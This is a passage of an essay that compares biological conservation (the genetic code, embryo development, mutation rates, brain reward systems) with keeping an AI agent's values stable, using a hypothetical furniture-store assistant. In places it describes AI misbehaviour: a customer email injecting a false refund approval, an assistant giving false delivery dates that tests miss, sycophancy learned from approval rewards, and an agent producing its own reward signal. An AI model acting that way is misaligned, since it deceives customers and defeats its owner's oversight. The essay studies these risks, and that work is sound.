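In each case the machinery works normally. The ribosome makes the viral protein as accurately as it makes the cell's own, so checking that the ribosome is intact would not reveal the infection. The assistant has a similar weakness, because the language model that reads the owner's instructions also reads customers' emails. If a customer wrote "The owner has approved a full refund" and the shared routine took this as evidence of what the owner wants, the refund tool, the accounts and the reply would all go wrong together, even though no file had changed. Anyone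 who can feed the waist false information therefore has wide influence over the assistant, as a value placed there does.

### Replacing a shared standard

When Friedlander and colleagues let a network grow while keeping the rank of its goal fixed, the nodes that formed the waist early usually remained the waist. They call this ossification, and predict that the waist of a real network should contain some of its oldest parts. By the time something better appears, too much depends on those parts to replace them.

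The internet's waist is the Internet Protocol, the common rules for addressing and forwarding data. The cables, optical fibre and radio below it have changed many times, as have the browsers, email and video calls above it. Version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the devices now in use. Engineers published a successor with far more addresses, IPv6, in the 1990s, but many networks still run both. The two versions are not directly compatible, so a company that adopts IPv6 still needs a way to reach everyone who has only IPv4, and it gains little by moving first. A new browser spreads much faster because its users do not have to wait for anyone else. Doyle and Csete note that the internet's protocols date from a time of small networks and trusted users. They list security and mobility among the resulting problems and report that experts still dispute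 the remedies.

The genetic code looks even harder to replace, but it has changed in some lineages. A cell that changed the meaning of one codon would put the wrong amino acid into every protein whose gene contains that codon, so biologists once proposed that the code was a "frozen accident" that could not change. But over four decades they have found alternative codes in more than 30 lineages, as Shulgina and Eddy (2021) recount in *A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes*. Their search of the genomes of bacteria and the similar microbes called archaea added five changes, all to codons that normally stand for the amino acid arginine. Parks, Chaumeil and colleagues (2026), in *Stop codon reassignment to tryptophan in members of the bacterial phylum Actinomycetota*, found that one family of gut bacteria had turned a stop codon into a codon for tryptophan,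 probably at least twice independently.

Shulgina and Eddy describe three ways a codon could change its meaning without ruining the cell's proteins. First, the codon may become very rare for unrelated reasons. The bacterium *Mycoplasma capricolum* has a small genome with few Gs and Cs, which probably nearly eliminated the stop codon UGA before a transfer RNA for tryptophan began to read it. Second, the codon may have two meanings for a time. The yeast *Candida albicans* still reads CUG as serine 97% of the time and as leucine 3% of the time. This ambiguity favours mutations that remove the codon from places where the wrong amino acid would do damage. Third, the cell may lose the transfer RNA that reads the codon efficiently, so its genes gradually switch to other codons with the same meaning. All three routes reduce the number of genes that rely on the old meaning before the new one takes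 over completely.

Genetic engineers do the same thing deliberately and much faster. Most amino acids have several codons, so an engineer can swap one codon for another without changing the protein. In C321.ΔA, an early recoded strain of *E. coli*, engineers replaced all 321 instances of one stop codon with another. The process also introduced 355 unintended mutations, and the bacteria took 60% longer to double in number, according to the review *Expanding the genetic code*.

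Jason Chin's group in Cambridge went further by building whole genomes. It removed three codons in 2019 to make a strain called Syn61, and seven in 2025 to make Syn57. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life* (2025) describes how the group made Syn57, which required changing more than 101,000 codons in a genome of four million letters. The group divided the genome into 38 fragments, put each into living bacteria, repaired the regions where recoding stopped or slowed growth, and joined the fragments. Syn57 lives, though ZME Science's *Scientists create synthetic organism that rewrites life's universal genetic code* reports that it grows more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*. Codons can also be removed outside bacteria. In *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code* (2026), Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues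 removed 13 codons from several important genes in an alga's chloroplasts, and the alga could still photosynthesise.

The genetic code can change, but it hardly ever has. More than 99% of known species of bacteria and archaea use the standard bacterial code, according to *gTranslate*. Bara Iniesta (2025), in *The Genetic Code Paradox*, finds this puzzling because the harm from recoding comes mainly from accidental mutations made during the process, not from the new code itself.

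One possible explanation is that the standard code is unusually good at limiting the damage when a cell misreads a codon, because it assigns similar codons to similar amino acids. In *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026) tested artificial codes outside living cells, and their results did not support this theory. They tested only some of the possible codes, so the theory may still be right.

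Another explanation resembles the story of IPv6. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) argue that constant gene exchange among microbes keeps the code uniform, while isolated lineages can diverge. A microbe with a different code could no longer use most of the genes around it. Several of the bacteria with variant codes live inside insect cells, where they have little contact with other microbes. But these bacteria also have very small genomes, so few of their genes depend on any one codon. They therefore fit both explanations. If exchange is the main cause, a slow changeover with both codes in use might be easier than a sudden switch. George Church's group has run two genetic codes in parallel, though so far only outside living cells (Pixel Magazine, *Cientistas fazem duas cópias do código genético correr em paralelo*, 2026).

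### Locking a new code in place

Recoding can prevent viruses from using the shared genetic code to multiply in a cell. Zürcher and colleagues in Chin's group worked with a version of Syn61 that cannot read the three codons missing from its genome. When an ordinary virus infects it, the ribosome stalls on those codons and the virus cannot multiply. But some viruses carry their own transfer RNA, which makes the cell read two of the codons as serine again.

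The group therefore reassigned those two codons by adding transfer RNAs that insert other amino acids, such as leucine or alanine, which garbles the proteins of an invading virus. The bacteria's own genes do not contain the two codons, so the bacteria are unaffected, but they also do not need the new code as long as no virus attacks. When the researchers grew them for many generations without viruses, bacteria lost the added transfer RNAs and, with them, their resistance.

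The group solved this by writing essential genes in the new code. A cell that loses the new meaning then makes faulty versions of proteins it needs to survive, and dies. The group calls this *code-locking*, and bacteria with a locked code stayed resistant. The engineers had deliberately entrenched a code that the bacteria could otherwise easily lose.

The engineers could have made a different code permanent in much the same way. By their count, the two codons can take 60 different combinations of meanings. This kind of lock preserves whichever combination they choose, good or bad, as long as the essential genes use it.

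The shared routine in the furniture business has a weaker lock, which fixes only the format of its answers. To lock in honesty as Zürcher and colleagues locked in a code, the owner would have to build tools that stop working when the routine misjudges what she wants. If she had described her wishes wrongly at the start, as she did with the rule about delays, she would then face their problem in reverse. Correcting the routine would break the tools, so she would have to rewrite them first.

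## Embryos and genomes: how selection and dependence keep a core unchanged

Some features of animal embryos have stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, even though nobody decided to keep them, unlike the new genetic code that engineers locked into bacteria. Mutations may alter these features as often as any others, but leave the altered animals with few descendants. Or something may prevent mutations from happening there. A designer could imitate selection by building a test that discards bad versions of an agent, or imitate protection from mutation by locking a file.

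### Embryos that look alike halfway through

The embryos of different vertebrates begin differently. A chick develops on top of a large yolk, while a mouse embryo first has to attach to the womb. Partway through development the two look similar, with a row of muscle blocks along the back and pouches at the throat, and then they diverge again. Biologists call this shared stage the *phylotypic stage* and the whole pattern the *developmental hourglass*, because species differ less in the middle than before or after it. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had proposed a simpler pattern in 1828, in which embryos start out alike and steadily grow apart.

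Kalinka, Varga and colleagues (2010), in *Gene expression divergence recapitulates the developmental hourglass model*, tested whether gene activity follows the hourglass too. They collected embryos of six fruit fly species, whose lineages separated up to 40 million years ago, and measured the activity of 3,019 genes in every two-hour interval of the first 16 hours. Gene activity differed least between the species at 8 to 10 hours, about when insects and their relatives reach their phylotypic stage.

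The team then tested whether chance alone or selection better explained the differences in gene activity between species. If activity changed only by chance, the differences would keep growing with the time since the species separated, whereas selection for a particular level of activity would limit them. Models that included such selection were the best fit for at least 80% of the genes at every time point. Among genes whose best level was the same in all six species, selection was strongest in the middle of development. Genes for immunity and wound response did not follow the hourglass pattern, probably because their activity depends on what happens to each embryo.

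In the same year, Domazet-Lošo and Tautz, in *A phylogenetically based transcriptome age index mirrors ontogenetic divergence patterns*, approached the question through the age of genes. They ranked zebrafish genes by how far back in evolution each one first appears, with 1 for the oldest, and calculated an average for each stage of the fish's life:

TAI = (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + …)

Here *p* is a gene's age rank and *e* is its activity, so a low index means that old genes dominate. The index was lowest at the phylotypic stage.

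The zebrafish result depended on how the index weights genes. Suppose an old gene of rank 1 has an activity of 10,000 and a younger gene of rank 5 has an activity of 100. The index is (10,000 + 500) / 10,100, or about 1.04, so the younger gene barely affects it. With the logarithms of the activities, 4 and 2, the index becomes (4 + 10) / 6, or about 2.33. Piasecka, Lichocki and colleagues (2013), in *The Hourglass and the Early Conservation Models*, found that the weights in the zebrafish data differed by a factor of up to 100,000, so a few very active genes had produced the hourglass. With logarithms, which are standard for such data, the oldest genes were most active early in development.

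Piasecka and colleagues also sorted 3,077 genes into seven groups, each most active at one stage, and compared several kinds of conservation. Regulatory DNA was most conserved for genes active in the middle of development, as the hourglass model predicts. But genes active at the beginning had the fewest duplications, which fits von Baer's view better. The stage that appears most conserved therefore depends on what biologists measure.

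Later work on flies supports the hourglass in regulatory DNA. Liu, Viales and colleagues (2021), in *The hourglass model of evolutionary conservation during embryogenesis extends to developmental enhancers*, compared two distant species and found the highest share of conserved enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when and where genes are active, at the phylotypic stage. *Temporal Dynamics of Gene Expression During Metamorphosis in Two Distant Drosophila Species* tested the hypothesis of a second hourglass during metamorphosis, when the larva turns into an adult, but found the most conserved gene activity near the start.

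Selection may not be the whole explanation either. In *Inter-embryo gene expression variability recapitulates the hourglass pattern of evo-devo*, Liu, Frochaux and colleagues (2020) measured gene expression in individual fly embryos that were genetically identical, so selection could not account for the differences among them. Those differences also followed the hourglass pattern. They propose that embryos regulate their genes differently at different stages, and that regulation in the middle of development absorbs disturbances better. If so, some mutations have little effect at that stage, and selection has less to remove. Past selection could have produced that robustness, however.

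### Parts that many others depend on

The biologist Rudolf Raff argued that genes and processes in distant parts of the embryo interact most in the middle of development, so a change anywhere has damaging side effects elsewhere. This would make selection strictest at that stage. Kalinka and colleagues think their results support Raff's explanation, although they did not measure the interactions.

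Many genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and together these genes form circuits. In 2006, Eric Davidson and Douglas Erwin proposed that a few small circuits, which they called *kernels*, have hardly changed since the main animal groups appeared. A kernel determines where in the embryo a body part will form. Its genes switch one another on, so losing any one of them stops the circuit, and the part doesn't develop at all.

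Davidson and Erwin's main example of a kernel is a five-gene circuit that starts gut formation in sea urchins and starfish. The circuit is nearly the same in both animals, although their lineages separated about 500 million years ago and much of the regulation around it differs. One gene switches on a second, the second switches on a third, and the third switches the second on again, which keeps the circuit running after the first signal has passed. Davidson and Erwin also identified a probable second kernel in the hearts of flies and vertebrates, and predicted several more. These cases are a small base for a general theory of body plans, and similarity alone does not prove that mutual dependence caused it.

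A kernel comes closer to fixing an outcome than the cell's general machinery does. It determines that a gut will form in a certain place, and genes that act later determine what kind of gut it will be.

The philosopher William Wimsatt has argued since the 1980s that this kind of dependence explains conservation in general, not only in embryos. He calls the process *generative entrenchment*. When many later steps rely on an early one, most changes to the early step are fatal or nearly fatal, so it rarely changes. Evolution then adds new steps that rely on it, which entrenches it further.

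The more parts depend on the one that changes, the less likely the change is to be harmless, and the chance falls quickly. Suppose that each dependent part has a 90% chance of still working after the change, independently of the others, and that the animal needs all of them. The change is then harmless 81% of the time with two dependent parts, but only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰) with forty. The furniture seller's assistant, whose forty tools all call one shared routine, would be in the same position if it rewrote that routine.

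Wimsatt's argument fits the hourglass only if the number of dependents peaks in the middle of development, as Raff thought. It would predict von Baer's pattern if all later steps depended on the first ones, but embryos can reach the middle from different beginnings. *An explanatory evo-devo model for the developmental hourglass* explored how the hourglass could arise, using simulated populations whose gene networks changed at random. An hourglass emerged under fairly general assumptions, with the oldest genes at its waist. The main requirement was that genes acting later in development have more specific functions.

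In some fruit flies, a new trait came to depend on a conserved protein. *Emerging Principles of Regulatory Evolution* (Prud'homme, Gompel and Carroll, 2007) describes this protein, Engrailed, which helps divide an insect's body into segments and is present in the rear half of the developing wing. Males of some species have a dark spot at the front of the wing tip. The spot evolved partly because the DNA that controls a pigment gene acquired sites where Engrailed attaches and switches the gene off, which keeps the pigment out of the rear. Engrailed itself did not change. A mutation in Engrailed could now spoil the wing spot as well as the segments, whereas a mutation in the pigment gene's wing control affects only the wing's colour.

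### Do important genes mutate less?

Explanations based on selection and entrenchment both assume that mutations occur in the core and do not survive. But a gene that varies little in a natural population may have lost many harmful mutations or received few in the first place. To distinguish these cases, biologists grow many lines of a plant from one ancestor and keep one randomly chosen seed per line in each generation, so harmful mutations persist unless they kill or sterilise the plant.

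In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) combined data from several such experiments on thale cress, a small weed that geneticists use as a standard plant. They also counted mutations that had arisen within individual plants, and found 58% fewer mutations inside genes than in the DNA nearby. Essential genes, which the plant cannot live without, had 37% fewer than other genes according to the main text, though the abstract gives two-thirds. They proposed that a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, which is common on essential genes, attracts the cell's repair machinery. They presented the result as a challenge to the view that mutation is "a directionless force in evolution".

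Much of this depended on telling real mutations from misread DNA. Sequencing machines make mistakes near long runs of one letter, so AAAGAAA may be read as AAAAAAA. *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applied conventional checks to 4,322 of the reported mutations, and only 160 passed. The figure for essential genes had come from a much larger set with looser checks. In the stricter data, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between essential genes and others. *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that purifying selection could explain a separate line of evidence, from wild plants, without any difference in mutation rates.

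Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2023), in *Author Correction*, acknowledged that their program had processed half of the data from one experiment twice, which may have added errors, but they stood by their conclusions. In *Reply to: Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) objected that the stricter data contained too few mutations to reveal a difference. They reported that more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several experiments showed the same pattern, including in essential genes. As a mechanism, they pointed to MSH6, a repair protein that attaches to the mark in question. In plants that lack its partner, MSH2, genes lose their advantage over other DNA.

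A more accurate method has not settled the matter. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Gene Expression and Low-Frequency Somatic Mutations in Arabidopsis* (2024), Waneka, Pate and colleagues, including Monroe, sequenced both strands of each DNA fragment so that they could identify errors on one strand. They found only seven mutations in six samples of ordinary plants, compared with 451 in plants without MSH2. Seven mutations were too few to compare genes, but the low number indicated that earlier counts of mutations arising within plants had been too high.

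The most recent evidence counts against special protection for essential genes, at least outside thale cress. In *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, Radrizzani and Hurst (2026) analysed 2,577 mutations in *E. coli* genes and 3,404 in yeast genes. In *E. coli*, the mutation rate of essential genes differed from that of other genes by only about 3.5%, which could be chance, and yeast showed no effect either. Radrizzani and Hurst accept that the 2023 criticism, which Hurst also worked on, had too little data in its test of essential genes. Their paper contains no new data on thale cress, so the original claim about that species remains unresolved.

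The broader claim, that genes mutate less than the DNA between them, has better support. Radrizzani and Hurst estimate that mutations are two to three times as frequent outside the protein-coding parts of *E. coli*'s genome as inside them. Nieto-Blázquez and Pfenninger (*Genes shielded, repeats exposed*, 2026) studied 420 mutations in a freshwater midge. They found 9.8% of them in exons, the parts of genes that remain in the finished messenger RNA, although exons made up 22.85% of the DNA they could check. Humans may be an exception. Barroso and Ragsdale (*Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, 2026) found higher predicted mutation rates in protein-coding genes than in DNA not under selection, though they caution that the estimates may be biased.

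Theory suggests that protection from mutation should cover many genes rather than a few. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* explains that a mutation that improves DNA repair helps only by reducing the number of harmful mutations in its carrier's offspring. Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters where a change would do harm, and each letter mutates once in 100 million generations. Halving that rate would spare five in every million offspring a harmful mutation. Chance can easily outweigh so small an advantage. A mechanism that protected 700 such genes would spare 3,500 in a million, so selection could favour it much more easily. Monroe and colleagues rely on this point, since the mark they describe occurs on many genes.

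Even the reported 37% reduction in mutations could not explain why very old genes have barely changed. At the same mutation rate and with one generation a year, each letter of a gene free from selection would change about five times in 500 million years. With the reduction, it would change about three times, and the original sequence would still be lost. Purifying selection is the main reason some genes have stayed nearly the same for that long. A lock that made harmful edits to an agent's values only a third less common would likewise delay the damage without preventing it.

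### The same outcome from different genes

Selection acts on what a gene does for the organism, so it can preserve a function while the genes behind it change. John True and Eric Haag named this *developmental system drift* in 2001. It differs from drift in an agent's values because only the means of producing the outcome change.

Yeast is a simple example, although it has no embryo. Yeast cells come in two mating types, *a* and alpha, and type *a* cells need a set of genes that alpha cells must keep off. In *Candida albicans*, a protein that only type *a* cells make, called a2, switches these genes on. In baker's yeast the genes are on by default, and a protein that only alpha cells make, called alpha2, switches them off.

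| Cell | *Candida*: a2 switches the set on | Baker's yeast: alpha2 switches the set off |
|---|---|---|
| Type *a* | a2 present, set on | alpha2 absent, set on |
| Type alpha | a2 absent, set off | alpha2 present, set off |
| Neither protein (made in the laboratory) | set off | set on |

In 2006, Annie Tsong, Alexander Johnson and colleagues reconstructed the change. The common ancestor used a2 to switch the set of genes on. In the lineage of baker's yeast, alpha2 gained the ability to switch the set off, and a protein present in both mating types became able to switch it on by itself. Both systems probably worked side by side for a time. Once a2 was no longer needed, the lineage lost it without harm, and the right genes stayed on in the right cells throughout.

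The overlap made the replacement possible, much as a codon with two meanings can ease a change in the genetic code. A kernel seems to offer no such overlap, because each of its genes needs the others and a half-replaced circuit can't build a gut. Selection therefore preserves a particular part only when evolution has no working route to a substitute. Smaller changes are common. *Quantitative Comparison of the Anterior-Posterior Patterning System in the Embryos* reports that the timing of the genes that lay out the body from head to tail, relative to the embryo's visible development, differs among five fruit fly species.

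The table's last row has a counterpart in the furniture business. Suppose one version of the assistant gives honest delivery dates by default, while another gives whatever date will close the sale unless a note in its memory forbids it. While the note is in place, the two write the same emails and pass the same tests. If the memory folder fails to load, only the first version stays honest. The owner's tests would preserve this difference only if some of them were run without the memory folder, just as there was little selection to preserve what yeast does without either protein.

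### What a single agent would have to supply

Selection preserves a function by eliminating the individuals in which it fails. When a mutation breaks a kernel, the embryo dies, and relatives with the intact version go on breeding. An assistant that edits its only copy has no intact version elsewhere, so if an edit damages its judgement of what the owner wants, it will use the damaged judgement to assess its next edit.

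Suppose one edit in a hundred harms the assistant's honesty and nobody notices. The chance that its honesty survives 100 edits is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the owner had a test that caught nine in ten harmful edits, and a saved copy to restore after each failure, the chance would rise to about 90%.

A test that selects among versions of an agent must reject those that lose its values, even if they still run. An embryo without a gut dies, but a furniture store's assistant that gives false delivery dates keeps running and may sell more tables. Natural selection preserves only what affects survival and reproduction, and honesty doesn't affect an agent's survival unless someone makes it a condition.

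Large populations also let selection act on slight harms. A fault that kills one animal in a thousand can still disappear over many generations. But if the owner tests each version of the agent on 300 invented customers, a version that misleads one customer in a thousand has a 74% chance of showing no failures.

Entrenchment also takes time. Over hundreds of millions of years, other parts have come to depend on the oldest parts of an embryo, while a rule the owner wrote last week may have nothing depending on it, however much she cares about it.

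A designer can make up for some of this by running many versions at once and letting an evaluator choose among them, as some coding agents already do. That supplies the copies and shortens the wait, but the result depends on what the evaluator measures. If the owner's tests counted only sales, running more copies would find a dishonest version sooner.

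## Drives in the animal brain: built-in reward signals and learned values

A brain is a closer match than an embryo or a genome for an agent that retrains its own weights, because it changes within a single life rather than over generations. Rats raised in different cages learn different things, yet nearly all of them end up seeking food, warmth and mates. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) explains this by dividing the brain into a small, largely innate part and a much larger part that learns. He thinks the innate part trains the other. If so, a conserved core directly influences the goals an animal pursues.

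### A part that learns and a part that trains it

The *learning subsystem* consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain. He argues that its signals are useless to the animal at first and improve only with experience, like the output of a neural network whose weights start out random. Genes still supply the learning rules, the wiring between regions and the speed at which each region learns, so the subsystem is not a blank slate.

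The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. Some of its circuits act without learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Other circuits send training signals to the learning subsystem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later part of the series, Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds to undernourishment. It produces the feeling of hunger, lowers fertility and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food.

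Sweetness shows how the training works. Nerves from the tongue follow a route that genes lay down in advance, so a fixed circuit can reward a baby for tasting sugar. Nothing in that circuit represents cakes or bakeries. A child learns those concepts later, and also learns how much reward each of them predicts. In the simplest model, each experience moves the prediction *V* part of the way towards the reward *r* that actually arrived:

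new V = V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.5, a slice of cake delivers a reward of 10, and the child at first expects nothing from it. Her prediction rises to 5 after one slice, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, and soon the sight of the bakery makes her ask to go in. If she lost her sense of sweetness and the reward fell to 0, the prediction would halve with each further slice. If she stopped eating cake, the prediction would not change, because she would have no new reward to compare it with.

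The child's wish to go to the bakery now influences which outcomes she pursues, so it is one of her values. The steering subsystem trained this wish but does not contain it.

### How good is the evidence for the division?

Byrnes draws partly on studies of newborns. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns do this.

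Another argument for the division is that the genome is too small to specify every connection separately. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The whole genome holds less than a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, which is under a fifth of a bit per granule cell. Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random. If so, other cells can use the mixed signals only by learning what they mean. The variety of cell types also fits the division. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the largest number of neuron types, as one would expect of many special-purpose circuits, whereas the cortex and cerebellum have more neurons but repeat similar units.

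Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject much of this, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex itself. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, and think the cortex can do useful things before it has learned anything. Byrnes reports that most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He says his confidence in the division comes mostly from how many facts it has helped him explain. This is weak support, because he chose the facts and often the explanations too. Innate rewards for food and innate aversion to pain are much less controversial than the exact boundary between the two subsystems.

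The steering subsystem also changes somewhat during life, though Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it relatively static. Mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus, and rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a greater appetite for it. Byrnes thinks such changes adjust a few settings, perhaps only one, whereas a learning circuit may adjust millions.

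### Pointing at a concept that does not exist yet

A reward for sugar is easy to build in because the tongue detects sugar. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that most things people care about have no such detector. Many people fear death, but genes cannot directly connect the thought of death to fear, because people learn the concept during their lives and the neurons that will represent it are not fixed in advance. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees has the same difficulty, because before training nobody knows which numbers in the network will represent trees.

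Turner concluded that genes build in fairly simple machinery and that complex values grow out of it indirectly. Genes could connect a concept to the right reaction if the concept reliably formed in the same place in every brain, but Turner thought this was unlikely because of people blind from birth. Their brains use the visual areas for other purposes, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere unusual. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do. At various times, Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several such concepts at between 3% and 8%.

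Critics replied that genes could identify a concept by examples rather than by its location. A circuit with a few crude templates of a tree, for example, could look for the neurons that responded most strongly to things matching them. Turner accepted that this was possible but doubted that it would work for abstract concepts. *The heritability of human values* criticises this way of thinking using behaviour genetics. One reply in its discussion estimates that describing our innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. Evidence that values run in families does not settle how genes affect them, since a gene that made praise slightly more rewarding would influence many values without referring to any of them.

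Byrnes calls Turner's difficulty a *symbol grounding problem*, and his answer resembles the critics' suggestion. The steering subsystem only has to send a training signal at the right moments, without finding the concept itself, so that a small learning circuit, a *predictor*, can find whatever brain activity goes with the signal. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* applies this to geese, which follow whatever suitable object (normally their mother) they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching.

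Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. Each time it responds, it trains a predictor to recognise the detailed pattern of activity that the object produces elsewhere in the brain. After the 16th hour, the training stops and the predictor keeps its settings permanently. A fixed connection carries its output to the steering subsystem, which can then reward the gosling for staying near the object. In this proposal, genes specify the detector, the time window and the connection, and the gosling learns from experience which object to treat as its mother. Goslings separated from their mothers will also imprint on boots and boxes.

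Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch and says he does not know the research on imprinting well. The sketch is compatible with Turner's conclusion because the genes never refer directly to the learned concept. They cause the gosling to acquire a link to it, and the quality of that link depends on the surroundings in which it forms.

A frozen predictor can also fail because its input comes from a brain that keeps learning. If the same activity later came to represent something else, the unchanged predictor would respond to the wrong thing. For example, the owner of the furniture business might label a few hundred emails as honest or misleading, train a small detector on the activity they cause inside the assistant's language model, and lock the detector's file. If the model were then trained again, that activity could come to represent something else, and the locked detector might miss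 misleading emails.

### Social approval

Approval is harder to recognize than a gosling's mother because it exists in someone else's mind, where no sense organ can detect it. A child who hears "Your aunt thought your drawing was wonderful" needs language and a good deal of knowledge about people to recognize the praise.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks the drive to win approval is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He also believes the desire occurs in every culture, although its strength varies greatly between individuals. Adults would be more pleased to hear that a film star secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. These are everyday observations, and learning could explain some of them, since babies usually get attention along with food and comfort.

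*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024, revised May 2026) describes how a fixed circuit might respond to approval without containing the concept. Innate detectors for faces and voices signal that another person is present. Predictors learn to produce the same signal when a person merely comes to mind. The signal briefly draws attention away from the body's own sensations, so any feeling the cortex predicts at that moment probably belongs to the other person. If that person is a friend and the feeling is pleasant, the steering subsystem issues a reward.

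The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. You therefore tend to get the reward when someone is pleased with you.

Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, less confident about the shift of attention, and considers the whole circuit speculative. In a discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. His answer to Turner therefore describes how a fixed core could point at approval, but no experiment has shown that human brains work this way.

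If they do, the same drive could produce very different values. Byrnes argues that people adopt the norms of those they like and admire, which may favour honesty in one group and ruthlessness in another. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Approval also influences which desires people regard as truly theirs. Someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone may think of the reading as a bad habit if their friends admire walkers.

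Byrnes lists helpfulness among the effects of this drive, but also sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy. If the furniture seller gave her assistant a fixed reward for customers' approval, it might learn both honesty from customers who appreciate the truth and flattery from those who prefer to hear good news.

### Voles that bond and voles that do not

Evolution has changed some drives even between closely related species. Prairie voles, which are small rodents, can form long-lasting pair bonds, while montane voles are polygamous. According to *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, bonded prairie voles prefer each other's company, attack strangers and become distressed when separated.

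The two species differ in where their brains respond to oxytocin, a hormone that influences social and parental behaviour in many kinds of animal. Cells detect it with proteins called receptors. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that prairie voles have more of these receptors in reward-related regions, including the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. In montane voles, the receptors are more concentrated in regions that control innate sexual behaviour. The same signal acting in different places is another case of old parts under new regulation. Byrnes assigns the nucleus accumbens to the learning subsystem, so the species may differ partly in what their brains learn from meeting a mate, rather than only in the signals the steering subsystem sends.

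Experiments with drugs seemed to show that prairie voles need oxytocin to form a bond. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that females given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer their partner to a stranger, while a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this preference. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens were more affectionate towards their partners.

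In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues tested whether the receptor was necessary by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce prairie voles without it. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* describes how they housed each vole with a member of the opposite sex for a week, then gave it a partner preference test, in which it could spend time beside its partner or a stranger. The voles without the receptor still preferred their partners, which surprised the researchers. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* notes that both males and females did so.

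A smaller loss of receptors can have a larger effect. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* reports that female prairie voles began to avoid social contact after their receptors were reduced by up to 40% in one of three brain regions. Voles that never had the receptor may develop other ways to bond, which an animal that loses some of its receptors later would not have. The experiments also measured different behaviors, and a vole that avoids unfamiliar animals may still be able to bond with a mate. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor might also affect other receptors, which could explain why they prevented bonding when the missing gene did not.

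Losing the receptor does have effects. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as voles met. When females without the receptor first sniffed unfamiliar males, they were less friendly than normal females and their nucleus accumbens was less active, but their affection for their partners still grew. Males without the receptor were friendlier than normal males towards unfamiliar females.

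Yeast kept its mating types while replacing the proteins that controlled them. Pair bonds in voles seem similarly independent of the oxytocin receptor, since they can form without it. Before 2023, a designer who wanted to preserve the bond by protecting one part of the vole would probably have chosen that receptor.

### Drugs that take over the reward signal

Food, company and many other rewards train the brain through dopamine. Dopamine is therefore the narrow middle of a bow-tie, and addictive drugs can exploit its fragility. The activity of many dopamine neurons follows the error in the learning formula, r − V. These neurons respond strongly to an unexpected treat and much less to a fully expected one. Cocaine blocks the proteins that clear dopamine away, so dopamine builds up even when nothing unexpectedly good has happened.

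In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of how this might affect learning. When the child's prediction for cake reaches 10, the error is 0 and the prediction stops rising. In Redish's model, a drug adds an amount *D* to the error, and the error never falls below *D*. If *D* is 2 and α is 0.5, every dose raises the predicted value by at least 1, however high it already is, so the drug would eventually seem more valuable than anything else.

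That version was too simple. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food causes no further prediction error. If cocaine always caused an error, rats would learn about the light even when the tone already predicted cocaine. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, and the rats learned little about the light, as they would with food. Cocaine still alters the training signal directly, but its value probably does not grow without limit.

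Artificial sweeteners affect the reward system more mildly than cocaine does. They activate the tongue's sweetness detectors but provide little or no energy, so the false signal starts at the tongue, whereas cocaine acts on a signal that many rewards share. Both work without changing the genes or the innate circuits. An artificial agent that could raise its own score could produce a false reward signal directly, without anything like a drug.

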